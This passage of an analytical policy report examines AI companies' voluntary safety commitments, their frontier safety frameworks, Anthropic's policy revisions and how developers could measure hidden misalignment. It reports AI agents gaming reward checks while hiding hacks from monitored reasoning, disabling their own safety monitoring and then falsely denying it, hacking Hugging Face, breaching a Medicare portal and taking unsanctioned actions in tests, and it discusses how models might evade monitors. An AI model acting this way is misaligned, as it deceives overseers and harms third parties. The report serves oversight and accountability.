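4. set out what it will do if a model reaches a threshold and, "in the extreme", not develop or deploy the model at all if it cannot keep the risk below the threshold;
5. keep investing in its ability to do all this;
6. assign people and resources to the work;
7. tell the public how it is carrying out these promises, unless that would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information out of proportion to the benefit;
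8. explain how outsiders take part, "if at all".

Each company had to publish a safety framework for severe risks before the next summit, in France in February 2025. The signatories also reaffirmed a list of practices that closely matches the eight White House commitments.

The fourth promise goes further than anything in CISA's pledge, because it commits a company to a result that may require it to give up a product. But each company sets its own thresholds, takes advice from its government only "as appropriate", and judges for itself whether a model has crossed them. It could set a threshold so high that no model would reach it for years. The text does not name anyone to check the companies and contains no penalty.

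The signatories also kept the right to change their approach if they publicly explain why. Under the text, that approach includes all eight promises. On a literal reading, a company could drop the promise not to deploy a dangerous model and still comply with the Seoul commitments, as long as it explained its reasons publicly.

### Who published a framework

The list of signatories later grew to 20. The UK government last added names to its official page, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), on 7 February 2025, shortly before the summit in France. In December 2025, ten months after the deadline, METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve published frameworks.

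All twelve frameworks come from signatories of the Seoul commitments. Ten are from the original 16 signatories: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI and xAI. The other two are from companies that signed later, the coding start-up Magic and the chipmaker Nvidia.

Eight signatories had not met the commitment to publish a safety framework. Four original signatories (Inflection AI, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI) and two that joined later (01.AI and MiniMax) had published none. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* treats the other two, IBM and Samsung, as partial cases. IBM summarised its existing AI governance without providing a framework for severe risks, and Samsung published a framework for AI that runs on devices.

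At least two of the eight companies that METR had found without a framework still lacked one in mid-2026. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which a panel of experts graded nine companies on evidence gathered up to 3 June, found no framework from Mistral or from Zhipu, now called Z.ai. The index did not cover the other six. DeepSeek and Alibaba had none either, but they had not signed the Seoul commitments.

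Even so, 12 out of 20 is a much better rate than for CISA's pledge. Its progress page covered at most 15% of the companies whose year was over. A framework is a single document with a single deadline, so outsiders can easily see when one is missing, and METR keeps a public list of the companies that have not published theirs. Cohere, Magic and Naver published frameworks even though they are not among the industry's leaders. This weakens an argument the companies without frameworks could make, that the commitments cover only models that match or exceed the most advanced ones and that they have none.

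### What the frameworks contain

A company can publish a framework that leaves out part of what it promised in Seoul. METR found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve frameworks, conditions for halting deployment in nine, and conditions for halting development in eight. Only six contain all three elements, and Cohere's contains none. The Seoul text also allows other kinds of threshold, such as estimates of risk, so a framework without capability thresholds doesn't necessarily break the promise, but one with no conditions for stopping is harder to defend.

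Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, examined the same twelve documents in more detail for SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation. They used 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. A company scores 0% on a criterion its framework does not mention, 50% for a structured approach with important gaps, and 100% for an exemplary one.

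The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, reducing them, and governing the whole process. Anthropic scored 26%, 21%, 41% and 49% on these, for an average of 34%, the highest of the twelve. The median was 18%.

| Company | SaferAI score | Conditions for halting deployment (METR) | Conditions for halting development (METR) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | Yes | Yes |
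| OpenAI | 33% | Yes | Yes |
| G42 | 24% | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | 21% | Yes | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | Yes | Yes |
| Microsoft | 18% | Yes | Yes |
| Amazon | 18% | Yes | No |
| xAI | 16% | Yes | No |
| Nvidia | 16% | No | Yes |
| Magic | 11% | No | Yes |
| Naver | 10% | Yes | No |
| Cohere | 8% | No | No |

These scores are low partly because the criteria are demanding. Stelling and colleagues call them aspirational, since nuclear power and aviation have had decades to develop their methods. A fairer comparison is with what AI companies have already shown to be possible. A company that matched the best of the twelve frameworks on each criterion would score 54%, three times the median.

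The gap is widest in governance, where a company that copied the best practices of its peers would score 75%, while the median score is 20%. Banks and companies in other industries already use risk committees and internal auditors, so most AI companies could adopt them now. In risk analysis, a company that copied the best practices would score only 39%, which suggests that nobody has yet worked out how to do it well.

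SaferAI helped G42 write its framework, which ranked third in the scoring by Stelling and colleagues. They disclose SaferAI's help and publish their reasoning for every score, so readers can check whether they were too generous.

### Unknown risks and loss of control

Some of the companies' lowest scores were on whether they commit to looking for unknown types of risk. Nine of the twelve scored 0%, and the other three scored 10%. Amazon and G42 say red-teaming may reveal new risks, and Nvidia says it may test for "emerging risks", but none of them describes a process for finding them. Most companies instead track two to four known risks, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks.

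Methods for a wider search exist. In 2022, Anthropic described open-ended red-teaming, in which testers look for any harmful behaviour they can find. OpenAI's first framework had a "dedicated workstream" for adding new categories of risk, but Stelling and colleagues found no equivalent in the current one. Meta does best at watching for new risks after release and commits to designing new tests for them. But its process starts only once a model can carry out a threat scenario from beginning to end, so it may miss dangers that are still developing.

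Hidden misalignment is a known danger, but the planned measures against it are limited. Stelling and colleagues scored companies on their measures against loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its developer's wishes and people can't stop it. The median score was 6%. OpenAI scored highest, at 30%, and nine companies scored 10% or less.

On misalignment, companies mostly offer research plans. Anthropic promised to develop "an affirmative case" that its models are safe, but gave no plan for doing so. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, wrote that it was "actively researching approaches". OpenAI listed properties that would make a model safe, such as an inability to carry out tasks on its own, but set no measurable thresholds for them. Google also declined to define an acceptable level of misalignment risk because it regards its capability levels for misalignment as "exploratory".

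Companies are much more precise about protecting model weights than about safeguards against misuse. Amazon scored highest on protecting weights, at 74%, with nearly three pages on its security measures, including the encryption standards it uses. The highest score for misuse safeguards was 40%. The promises get vaguer as the problem gets harder to observe, and CISA's pledge is similarly more specific about disclosure policies than about vulnerability classes.

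Some of this vagueness is reasonable. A company can't specify a measure that nobody has invented, and a vague promise may be more honest than a precise one it can't keep. But the vagueness means that the central Seoul promise commits companies to little on hidden misalignment, because they can't show that a risk is below a threshold without a way to measure it.

### What the scores leave out

Stelling and colleagues caution that they scored companies' documents rather than their conduct. A company that wrote good promises and ignored them would still score well, and a short framework would score badly even if the company's staff were careful. The researchers also checked only whether a framework describes a process, not whether the process works. For instance, a company could get credit for a threshold set too high to catch a dangerous model in time.

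xAI's conduct was worse than its documents. Its framework committed it to share evaluation results, but in July 2025 it released Grok 4 without a model card. Its draft framework of February 2025 had contained specific capability thresholds, and according to Stelling and colleagues, Grok 4 exceeded the ones for cyberattacks. When xAI published the final version that August, the thresholds were gone. xAI had also replaced "would" with "may" in several places and dropped its commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards.

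Assessments that cover more than the safety frameworks rank the companies differently. Stelling and colleagues scored Meta slightly above Google DeepMind, for example, but AI Lab Watch's broader assessment gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. Independent evaluators could help settle such differences by comparing the frameworks with what companies do, but all twelve companies scored 0% on committing not to interfere with what outside evaluators publish.

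### Promises that depend on rivals

Several companies have made their safeguards depend on what their competitors do. OpenAI revised its framework in 2025 so that it could adjust its requirements in response to rivals. Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework, unlike version 2.0, allows the company to justify a release on the grounds that the model adds little to the risk competitors' models already pose. Meta's strictest threshold applies only if a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. Anthropic's policy of May 2025 allowed it to lower its safeguards if another company developed an equally dangerous model without them.

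The case for such clauses is strongest for misuse. Suppose companies A and B both have models that can explain how to make a dangerous pathogen, but A's model refuses 99% of such requests and B's refuses 50%. People A turns away can go to B, so A's stricter safeguards prevent little harm, and A may lose customers whose harmless questions it blocks by mistake. The Frontier Model Forum, to which OpenAI and Google belong, argued in 2025 that fixed thresholds could put a company at a disadvantage if its competitors go ahead with weaker safeguards.

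But if A then relaxes its safeguards, B has even less reason to improve, because the people it turns away can now go to A. Each company can cite the other to justify its weaker safeguards without breaking its promise. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers made this objection to all the developers with such clauses, warning of a collective race to the bottom.

The case is also much weaker for misalignment. A misaligned model at one company does not replace a misaligned model at another, so the risks add up. If three companies each have an independent 1% chance of losing control of a model, the chance that at least one does is about 3%. If one company eliminates its own risk, the total falls to about 2%, even if the other two do nothing to reduce theirs.

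Google also made some of its wording less specific in version 3.0. Version 2.0 gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate of progress as an example of its threshold for AI-accelerated research, and it named three councils that oversee safety decisions. Version 3.0 refers only to "substantially accelerating" progress and to an "appropriate governance function". Google writes that it balances "safety with innovation", but Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for the weaker wording. If they are right, Google fell short of its Seoul promise to explain such changes.

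Google also strengthened its framework in some respects. The Future of Life Institute credits it with extending the framework to cover manipulation, misalignment and the use of models inside the company, but the institute's reviewers concluded that Google had effectively voided its earlier commitments to pause.

### How Anthropic replaced its promise to pause

Anthropic's revisions are the best documented and probably the most far-reaching. Its first policy, from September 2023, defined capability levels and the safeguards each would require. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level.

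Anthropic then loosened parts of its policy. In October 2024 it disclosed that it had finished one round of tests three days late, and it extended the interval between rounds from three months to six to avoid rushed work. In March 2025 it dropped a commitment to define the tests for each level of safeguards before any of its models needed the level below it. Two months later it stopped requiring one of its security standards to protect against sophisticated insiders, arguing that the dangers involved did not warrant that protection.

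Anthropic gave a reason for each change, and some of the reasons were good. For example, rushed tests may well be worse than less frequent ones. The company also added new thresholds and reports. But many of the changes made the policy easier to keep, which a reader who followed only the explanations might not notice.

The largest change came in version 3.0, on 24 February 2026, when Anthropic removed its unilateral promise to pause. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), now in version 3.4, attributes the change to a collective action problem, in which each company's sensible choice leads to a bad result for everyone. If one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic therefore separates its own plans from its recommendations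 for the whole industry, and says it "cannot commit to following" those recommendations unilaterally.

The company still promises to delay development and deployment in two situations, both of which concern models that cross its threshold for automated AI research:

- Anthropic has such a model, or will imminently, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. It will then delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
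- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument. It will then delay as needed to match their level of safety.

This leaves out the situation that seems most likely, in which several companies are close together and at least one is careless. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too, but does not promise to.

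One of the Future of Life Institute's reviewers judged that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board", and the institute called on the company to reverse it. Stelling and colleagues were milder, noting that Anthropic, unlike xAI and Google, published extensive reasoning for the change. On a literal reading of the Seoul text, publishing that reasoning may be enough to keep the commitments.

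Anthropic's argument deserves to be taken seriously because a pause by one of several similar companies might gain the world very little time. But the argument depends on a prediction about what rivals would do, and Anthropic had a commercial interest in its conclusion. The company concedes that the situation it describes "has not yet arisen", so it gave up the promise before finding out whether a pause would have the effect it feared or whether other companies would also pause.

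By mid-2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind had all expressed support for having the option to slow or pause development. The Future of Life Institute notes that every such call was conditional on others stopping at the same time, and that no company committed to going first.

### What reaching a threshold triggered

In November 2026 Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold for automated AI research, which it had set because AI that speeds up its own development could make every other danger arrive sooner. The threshold is met if models can replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It is also met if Anthropic observes or expects a doubling in the pace of AI progress, provided that automation is plausibly a large part of the cause and further acceleration seems likely.

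A doubling means making two years' normal progress in one year. In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings three times as much computing power and algorithms that are three times as efficient, a ninefold gain. Two such years would bring an 81-fold gain (9 × 9), so the threshold is a gain of about 81 times in a single year, rather than 18 times.

Anthropic reworded this definition in April 2026 and again in July. The July version clarifies that the threshold is not met if overall progress is steady or slowing, even if it would be far slower without AI. The company admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

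Anthropic made the announcement on 10 November in a filing for its stock market listing. The company based its decision on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress" (quoted in Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). A day earlier it had written that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. METR had found that Anthropic was developing its AI about twice as fast as a year before (AP, 2026). In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR also thought it plausible that the company's models had crossed the threshold by July.

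Acting on expectations makes sense here because much of the evidence arrives late. In a filing on 2 November, Anthropic acknowledged that it had previously identified a significant acceleration only after it had occurred. But outsiders can't check the forecast because they haven't seen it. The filing does not specify the size or date of the expected acceleration, or which models are expected to cause it.

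Zinner also found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. The policy does not require one, since Anthropic only has to discuss thresholds in its risk reports, which it publishes every three to six months. The public may have learned of the decision in November mainly because Anthropic was selling shares.

At this threshold, the policy commits Anthropic to five measures:

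- complete ambitious research projects on security against the best-resourced attackers;
- keep records of all critical AI development work, and use AI to search them for threats from both people and AI systems;
- examine its models systematically for signs of misalignment;
- become better at finding ways around its own safeguards than the outsiders in its bug bounty programmes;
- publish risk reports on all of this, with outside review.

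Anthropic had begun some of this work well before November, and had launched the security projects by April. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that on 6 October, nearly three months early, the company reached its goal for finding weaknesses in its safeguards, although that goal covered only chemical and biological weapons. The measures are useful, and the threshold gave the company a reason to prepare them in advance.

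None of them requires Anthropic to stop training or releasing models. An earlier, stricter version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed the company to deploy or even store a model that had passed a threshold only if the required safeguards were in place. If they were not ready, the company had to act promptly to reduce the risk.

Anthropic recommends much more for the industry as a whole at this point. It says a developer should be able to argue convincingly that even attackers backed by the most capable states could not use its models to cause a catastrophe, that its chief executive could not misuse them, and that the models have no dangerous goals. Anthropic does not promise to meet this standard alone.

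It is also unclear whether the announcement triggered either of the two promises to delay. Both depend on a model that crosses the threshold, and Anthropic had announced only that it expected one. Even if that counts, neither promise would apply unless the company had clear evidence either that no competitor was close or that all of them were safe. In the filing, Anthropic wrote that it was still "evaluating the implications" of its decision.

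Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that on 30 November Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the pause in an essay. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that keeping control of a model depends partly on developers being "willing (or required)" to withhold it if they see signs of trouble.

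Anthropic was willing to pause in this case, but its policy probably did not require it. Version 3.4 was still in force when Anthropic updated its policy page on 2 December, so the company had not made the pause a rule. A pause on general release also does little about the danger behind this threshold, because AI speeds up AI research inside the company, where staff can keep using models that customers cannot buy.

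## What developers can report about hidden misalignment

CISA asks signatories for "measurable progress", and a company can measure its progress on default passwords by counting the products that use them. No test reliably finds hidden misalignment, so a developer has to measure something related to it. That measurement can improve while the problem gets worse, as happened in one of Google's training runs.

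### A figure that improved for the wrong reason

Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read this text for signs of trouble. Developers also penalise models in training for reward hacks, which are shortcuts that earn a good grade without doing the task properly. In a coding task, for example, a model might write a program that recognises the grader's test cases and returns the expected answers. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a run in which Google accidentally applied such a penalty to the model's written reasoning, so the model could lose marks for mentioning a shortcut.

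*Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Google's safety report on its new model, states that words about hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning during training, while signs of hacking in its solutions rose by 26% (quoted in Cheng, 2026, *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*). The share of hacks the model left unmentioned rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end.

Suppose the signs of hacking track the number of hacks, and the model took 100 shortcuts at the start and 126 at the end. It would have left 11 undisclosed at the start and 46 at the end. A developer that counted only the words could report a 61% improvement, although undisclosed shortcuts had roughly quadrupled. The 61% figure would also overstate the fall in disclosed shortcuts, from 89 to 80.

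Under a pledge worded like CISA's, the 61% would count as measurable progress. A developer that had never checked the solutions would probably believe its own figure, so it could report it honestly.

In a comparable Google run, the grader could no longer see the reasoning, and the model wrote about hacks at a roughly constant rate. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the model to stop writing about them in the penalized run. Both findings come from small-scale work, and the penalized run was not part of any production model, so the exact percentages may not apply elsewhere.

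To calculate the share of hacks that the model did not mention, Google had to be able to identify hacks from the solutions. A model with a hidden aim might produce good solutions until it had an opportunity to act, and its developer could then count only the cases in which the model mentioned that aim. Google reports that Gemini 4 Argon did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests designed to tempt it to do so. This is reassuring, but a model that recognised the tests might have behaved the same way.

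A useful test may also be developed only after a model's release. Cheng notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro, an earlier Google model, has more control over what it writes in its reasoning than any current model. Nobody knew this when Google released it, because CoTControl, the test that revealed it, did not exist yet.

### Anthropic's argument that the risk is low

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report is probably the fullest account any developer has volunteered of how misaligned its models might be. It is 186 pages long, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). It focuses on Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased model, Model 2, that Anthropic considered slightly more capable overall.

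The report contains no single measurement of misalignment. Anthropic instead makes an argument with eight claims, most of which concern three kinds of misalignment:

- **Known misalignment.** Anthropic has seen its models misbehave, but expects little harm from it and thinks it would probably prevent a catastrophe.
- **Unknown misalignment that appears only in certain contexts.** The company again expects little harm and thinks its safeguards would probably work.
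- **Unknown misalignment that is severe and pervasive.** Anthropic thinks this very unlikely to exist, but only "somewhat likely" to be mitigated if it does.

Much of this depends on the first of the eight claims, that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to deliberately defeat the oversight Anthropic relies on. A long search that finds nothing severe is good evidence that there is little to find if models are bad at hiding, but much weaker evidence if they are good at it.

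Part of the evidence comes from models that Anthropic deliberately trained to be misaligned. Their bad behaviour was easy to see, so the company infers that it would probably notice severe misalignment that arose by accident. The inference is reasonable for crude misalignment but weaker for a subtle kind that nobody has yet managed to produce on purpose.

Anthropic also argues that a model trying to cause harm inside the company would probably have to try many times, and that monitoring would catch at least one attempt. If monitoring catches one attempt in five, a model that makes ten attempts will escape notice about 11% of the time (0.8^10). This assumes that every attempt has the same independent chance of being caught, but a model that could tell when nobody was watching might escape every time.

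The report includes plenty that does not flatter Anthropic. The company raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", though it thought the evidence could still support the old rating. It disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in a classifier that filters dangerous requests. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* lists several training mistakes that Anthropic also disclosed. The company had exposed models' written reasoning to grading pressure, much as Google did, and had directly trained on misaligned behaviour during a production run. It had also let agents with access to sensitive resources run without monitoring or restrictions.

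These admissions make the report more credible than a list of successes would be. But Anthropic removed some examples from the public version. It may have had a good security reason, since such examples could help someone avoid the monitoring. Jurkovic and colleagues read a fuller version for METR, and some of these examples led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

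### What METR made of the argument

METR's best guess in October was that Anthropic was right about the level of risk. But Jurkovic and colleagues based this view mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and less on the company's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

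METR had also relied partly on limited capabilities a year earlier. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) assessed Anthropic's summer 2025 models, an exercise meant as practice for possible future obligations. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agreed with the conclusion but warned that some misaligned reasoning could escape the tests. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which covers the February 2026 report, was harsher. Anthropic's case there rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff.

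| Anthropic's assessment | Anthropic's rating | METR's view |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025, sabotage | Very low | Agreed, partly because capabilities were limited |
| February 2026, automated research | Very low | The report did not adequately support the conclusion |
| August 2026, misalignment | Low | Agreed, mainly because capabilities were limited |
| August 2026, automated research | Low | Agreed, but thought the report understated how fast research was accelerating |

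A model's limited capability is a good reason to think it is safe today, but it is a poor measure of progress on alignment, because developers work hard to make models more capable. If Anthropic's next model were just as misaligned but much more capable, the argument that it is safe because of its limited capability would be weaker.

The last row of the table is from November. Anthropic had written in August that AI made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast, according to a Benzinga story on Webull. METR saw a private version of the report and extensive internal data, and concluded that the company had understated the acceleration. This matters for misalignment too, because a model's hidden aims are much harder to observe than the speed of research, which the developer's published account still understated.

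Outsiders can't easily check METR's conclusion either. METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's stated aim was to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

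### Incidents that came to light

Misalignment sometimes produces an event that a company can record. By 16 October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...* (2026). In the best-known incident of that summer, an OpenAI agent under test hacked the AI company Hugging Face. X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026) reports that the hack surprised officials, and that OpenAI said in August it would slow model development while it overhauled its research and training systems.

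The count of nineteen includes only cases OpenAI found and published, so it has the same weakness as a count of CVE records. Cases could cluster in May and June because the agents behaved worse in those months, because OpenAI searched those months more thoroughly, or because it had not finished investigating cases from later months. A rival with no published cases might have safer agents or might not have looked.

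How long a company takes to tell the people affected is easier to interpret. In June an OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal, but the government did not hear of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Setting a deadline for such notices would not require a theory of misalignment.

The cause is harder to record. *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (ABC News, 2026) reports that agents twice treated routine instructions as permission to weaken OpenAI's safety monitoring, and that one then falsely denied it. OpenAI thought the behaviour might be harmless over-persistence but had no satisfying explanation. To be accurate, it would have to record the root cause as "unknown", whereas a software maker that fixes an SQL injection bug can name one.

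The number of incidents a developer finds depends on how it searches, as Anthropic's experience shows. Its first scan covered about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and missed one of the company's four cases of unauthorised access. Anthropic came across the records of the fourth case while gathering transcripts to share with METR. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial pass flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The wider search found the same four cases and no others of similar or greater severity.

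This result is strong for conspicuous incidents but weaker for well-hidden ones, because a model that could disguise its actions from Claude might also have got past this search.

Outsiders sometimes find misaligned behaviour before the developer does. On 4 August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported that Anthropic's Mythos 5 had gone beyond its instructions in a cybersecurity test. AISI had deliberately given the model internet access, and the model ran without its usual cyber safeguards. In nine of 43 runs it took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Anthropic published its risk report ten days after AISI's disclosure, before it had reviewed the transcripts of those runs.

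### An illustrative pledge for AI developers

This illustrative table adapts CISA's seven goals to AI developers. No company or agency has proposed it. As in CISA's pledge, each company would have one year from signing. Unlike CISA's signatories, companies would have to publish the figures in the third column even if they had made no progress.

| CISA's goal | Illustrative duty for AI developers | What to publish | Is there a usable measure? |
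|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-factor authentication | Require a second check, by a person or a separate system, before an agent takes a high-risk action | Share of such actions checked | Yes, for coverage |
| Default passwords | Stop giving agents open internet access or broad permissions by default | Number of internal systems and products that still do | Yes |
| Vulnerability classes | Reduce one named class of misalignment | Nothing that would settle the matter | No |
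| Security patches | Move users off models with serious known misbehaviour | Share of use still on those models | Yes, where the developer runs the model |
| Vulnerability disclosure policy | Protect outsiders who test for and report unsafe behaviour in good faith | The policy | Yes |
| CVE records | Publish a numbered record of each serious incident | Dates, harm, suspected cause and extent of the search | Yes, except for the cause |
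| Evidence of intrusions | Give customers logs of what agents did for them | Contents of the logs and how long they last | Yes |

The disclosure policy needs the least change to carry over. It would keep CISA's four terms and extend them to cover unsafe behaviour as well as security flaws.

The pledge's goal of giving customers logs also applies well to AI agents. The logs should record which files an agent opened, which commands it ran and who approved them, because a customer who sees only the agent's own summary may miss whatever it left out. The agent's reasoning may be useful too, but Google's training run is a good reason not to rely on it.

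To require incident records, the pledge would have to define a serious incident, for example as one in which an agent enters a system without permission, weakens the monitoring of its own actions or gives a false account of what it did. Each record would give the dates when the incident happened, when the company found it and when the company told those affected. Companies would also have to state how many transcripts they had searched and how, because otherwise the easiest way to report fewer incidents would be to search less.

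Suppose a developer then chose a class of misalignment to reduce. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) suggests two candidates, motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task, to which the company partly attributes its incidents. Both labels describe behaviour, whereas "SQL injection" also describes a coding mistake that programmers know how to make impossible. Nobody knows an equivalent way to remove motivated reasoning from a model.

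A developer could try to measure the behaviour by repeating AISI's test, in which Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in about 21% of runs. If a new model took none in 43 runs, the developer could announce a 100% reduction, but a model with a true rate of almost 7% would still produce 43 clean runs one time in 20. To rule out a rate above one in a million with 95% confidence, the developer would need about three million clean runs.

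Even three million runs would cover only situations like the test. More runs wouldn't show whether the new model had learned to recognise the test, or whether training had removed the behaviour there and left it elsewhere. Anthropic's own plans reflect this difficulty. Cheng points out that the company's Frontier Safety Roadmap sets public goals for some of its highest priorities but none for alignment.

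A more honest version of this duty would have companies measure their tests instead of their models. Outsiders could secretly plant harmful behaviours in copies of a company's model, and the company would publish how many its auditors found. Even the best tool in the AuditBench experiment failed in many runs, so companies have room to make measurable progress. Natural misalignment may be harder to find than the planted kind, but a company that misses many planted behaviours should not put much trust in a clean result on its real model.

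The pledge could also require companies that report what a model admits to report what the model did. Under that rule, Google would have had to publish the 61% fall together with the rise in silent hacks.

### Whether outside reviewers can replace a metric

Supporters of outside review would reply that a single number is unnecessary. Bank supervisors examine a bank's records, question its staff and form a judgement without reducing its safety to one figure. Amodei cited bank supervision in September 2026 when he committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's.

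METR had already tried a version of this from 16 February to 16 March 2026, when it assessed the risk from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). In its June progress report, METR (2026) argued that periodic reviews of a whole company are much more promising for misalignment than the usual assessment of a single model at its public release. A company may use a model internally for months before selling it, and a review at release would miss that period. METR also found that deep access let it put bounds on the risk with fewer caveats.

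Anthropic has since widened METR's access. 春夏冬 (2026) reports in the Japanese news article *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* that in October six METR staff began receiving nearly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk team. They also have company computers and desks, and Anthropic cannot veto publication of their risk analysis.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not, because METR is too small and too close to the company, and because Anthropic can withdraw any authority it grants. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges thinks the independence rules for accountants would probably force METR to step aside.

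METR's published verdicts are some evidence against the charge that it is too close to the developers it evaluates. In February it told Anthropic that the company's conclusion lacked adequate support, and in October and November it criticised two more sections. But these criticisms don't show that METR has the authority of a bank supervisor. A company can decide not to renew its arrangement with an evaluator it invited, while a bank can't ask its supervisor to leave.

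Cotra argues that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature because companies do not yet make structured, standardised claims about risk that anyone could cleanly verify or falsify. An accountant can check a balance sheet against bank statements, but neither the developer nor an evaluator with full access to a model has a reliable test for hidden misalignment.

So reviewers can only partly replace a metric. They can find that a company has left out unfavourable examples, overlooked records or understated a trend, and they can judge whether its conclusion follows from its evidence. Anthropic's fourth incident suggests that even preparing for a review can help. But two competent reviewers could read the same evidence and disagree about whether a model has hidden aims, so a pledge that relies on their judgement should call for at least two separate teams.

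The pledge would also need terms for what reviewers may publish. Anthropic made no redactions to METR's October review, which rested on a single internal document. METR saw far more in the following assessment, and Anthropic redacted most of the important evidence. Deeper access may often lead to more redaction. METR responded by publishing a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and a pledge could require the same table from every reviewer.

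## What earlier voluntary programmes in the chemical industry achieved

CISA's pledge has no comparison group, and nobody recorded what AI companies would have done without their promises to the White House. Two older programmes for cutting toxic pollution are easier to judge, because US law made factories report their toxic releases whether or not their owners had joined. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has collected these reports in the Toxics Release Inventory since 1987, before either programme began.

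### Selection and free-riding

Suppose ten companies, each releasing 100 tonnes of pollution a year, join a programme to cut it. They have already ordered cleaner equipment and would cut their releases by 25% without the programme. After a few years their total has fallen from 1,000 tonnes a year to 700, and the organisers announce a 30% cut. The programme caused 50 tonnes of that 300-tonne reduction, because the other 250 tonnes would have been cut anyway.

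Comparing members with outsiders can still mismeasure a programme's effect if the companies that join differ from those that don't. This error is called selection bias. Suppose members cut their releases by 30% but would have cut them by 25% without the programme, so its true effect is five percentage points. If outsiders cut theirs by 10% over the same years, the comparison puts the effect at 20 points. Selection bias can also hide a real effect. If the dirtiest companies join to improve their image, and the programme raises their cut from 5% to 10%, they will look no better than the outsiders.

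Free-riding is a separate problem. The extra 50 tonnes might come from five members that each cut ten tonnes more than they had planned, while the other five did nothing extra but can still use the programme's name in their advertising. Lenox (2004) notes in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* that the costs of failing to self-regulate often fall on a whole industry rather than on individual firms, so each firm is tempted to leave the work to others.

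### Responsible Care

The main US trade association for chemical companies, then called the Chemical Manufacturers Association, started Responsible Care in October 1989. Five years earlier, an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) reports that the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990.

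Every member of the association had to adopt the programme's ten principles and six codes, which contained more than 100 management practices. The codes prescribed practices but set no limits on pollution. One called for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without giving a figure, and King and Lenox point out that a company could meet it by using less paper in its offices. Members assessed their own progress each year in a report signed by the chief executive. A member of the association's board described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had never expelled a company for falling short.

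King and Lenox followed about 1,500 chemical firms and their 3,606 plants from 1987 to 1996. The programme included 130 of these firms in 1990 and 160 by 1996. The researchers weighted each chemical by its toxicity, then compared each plant's releases with those expected for its size and line of business.

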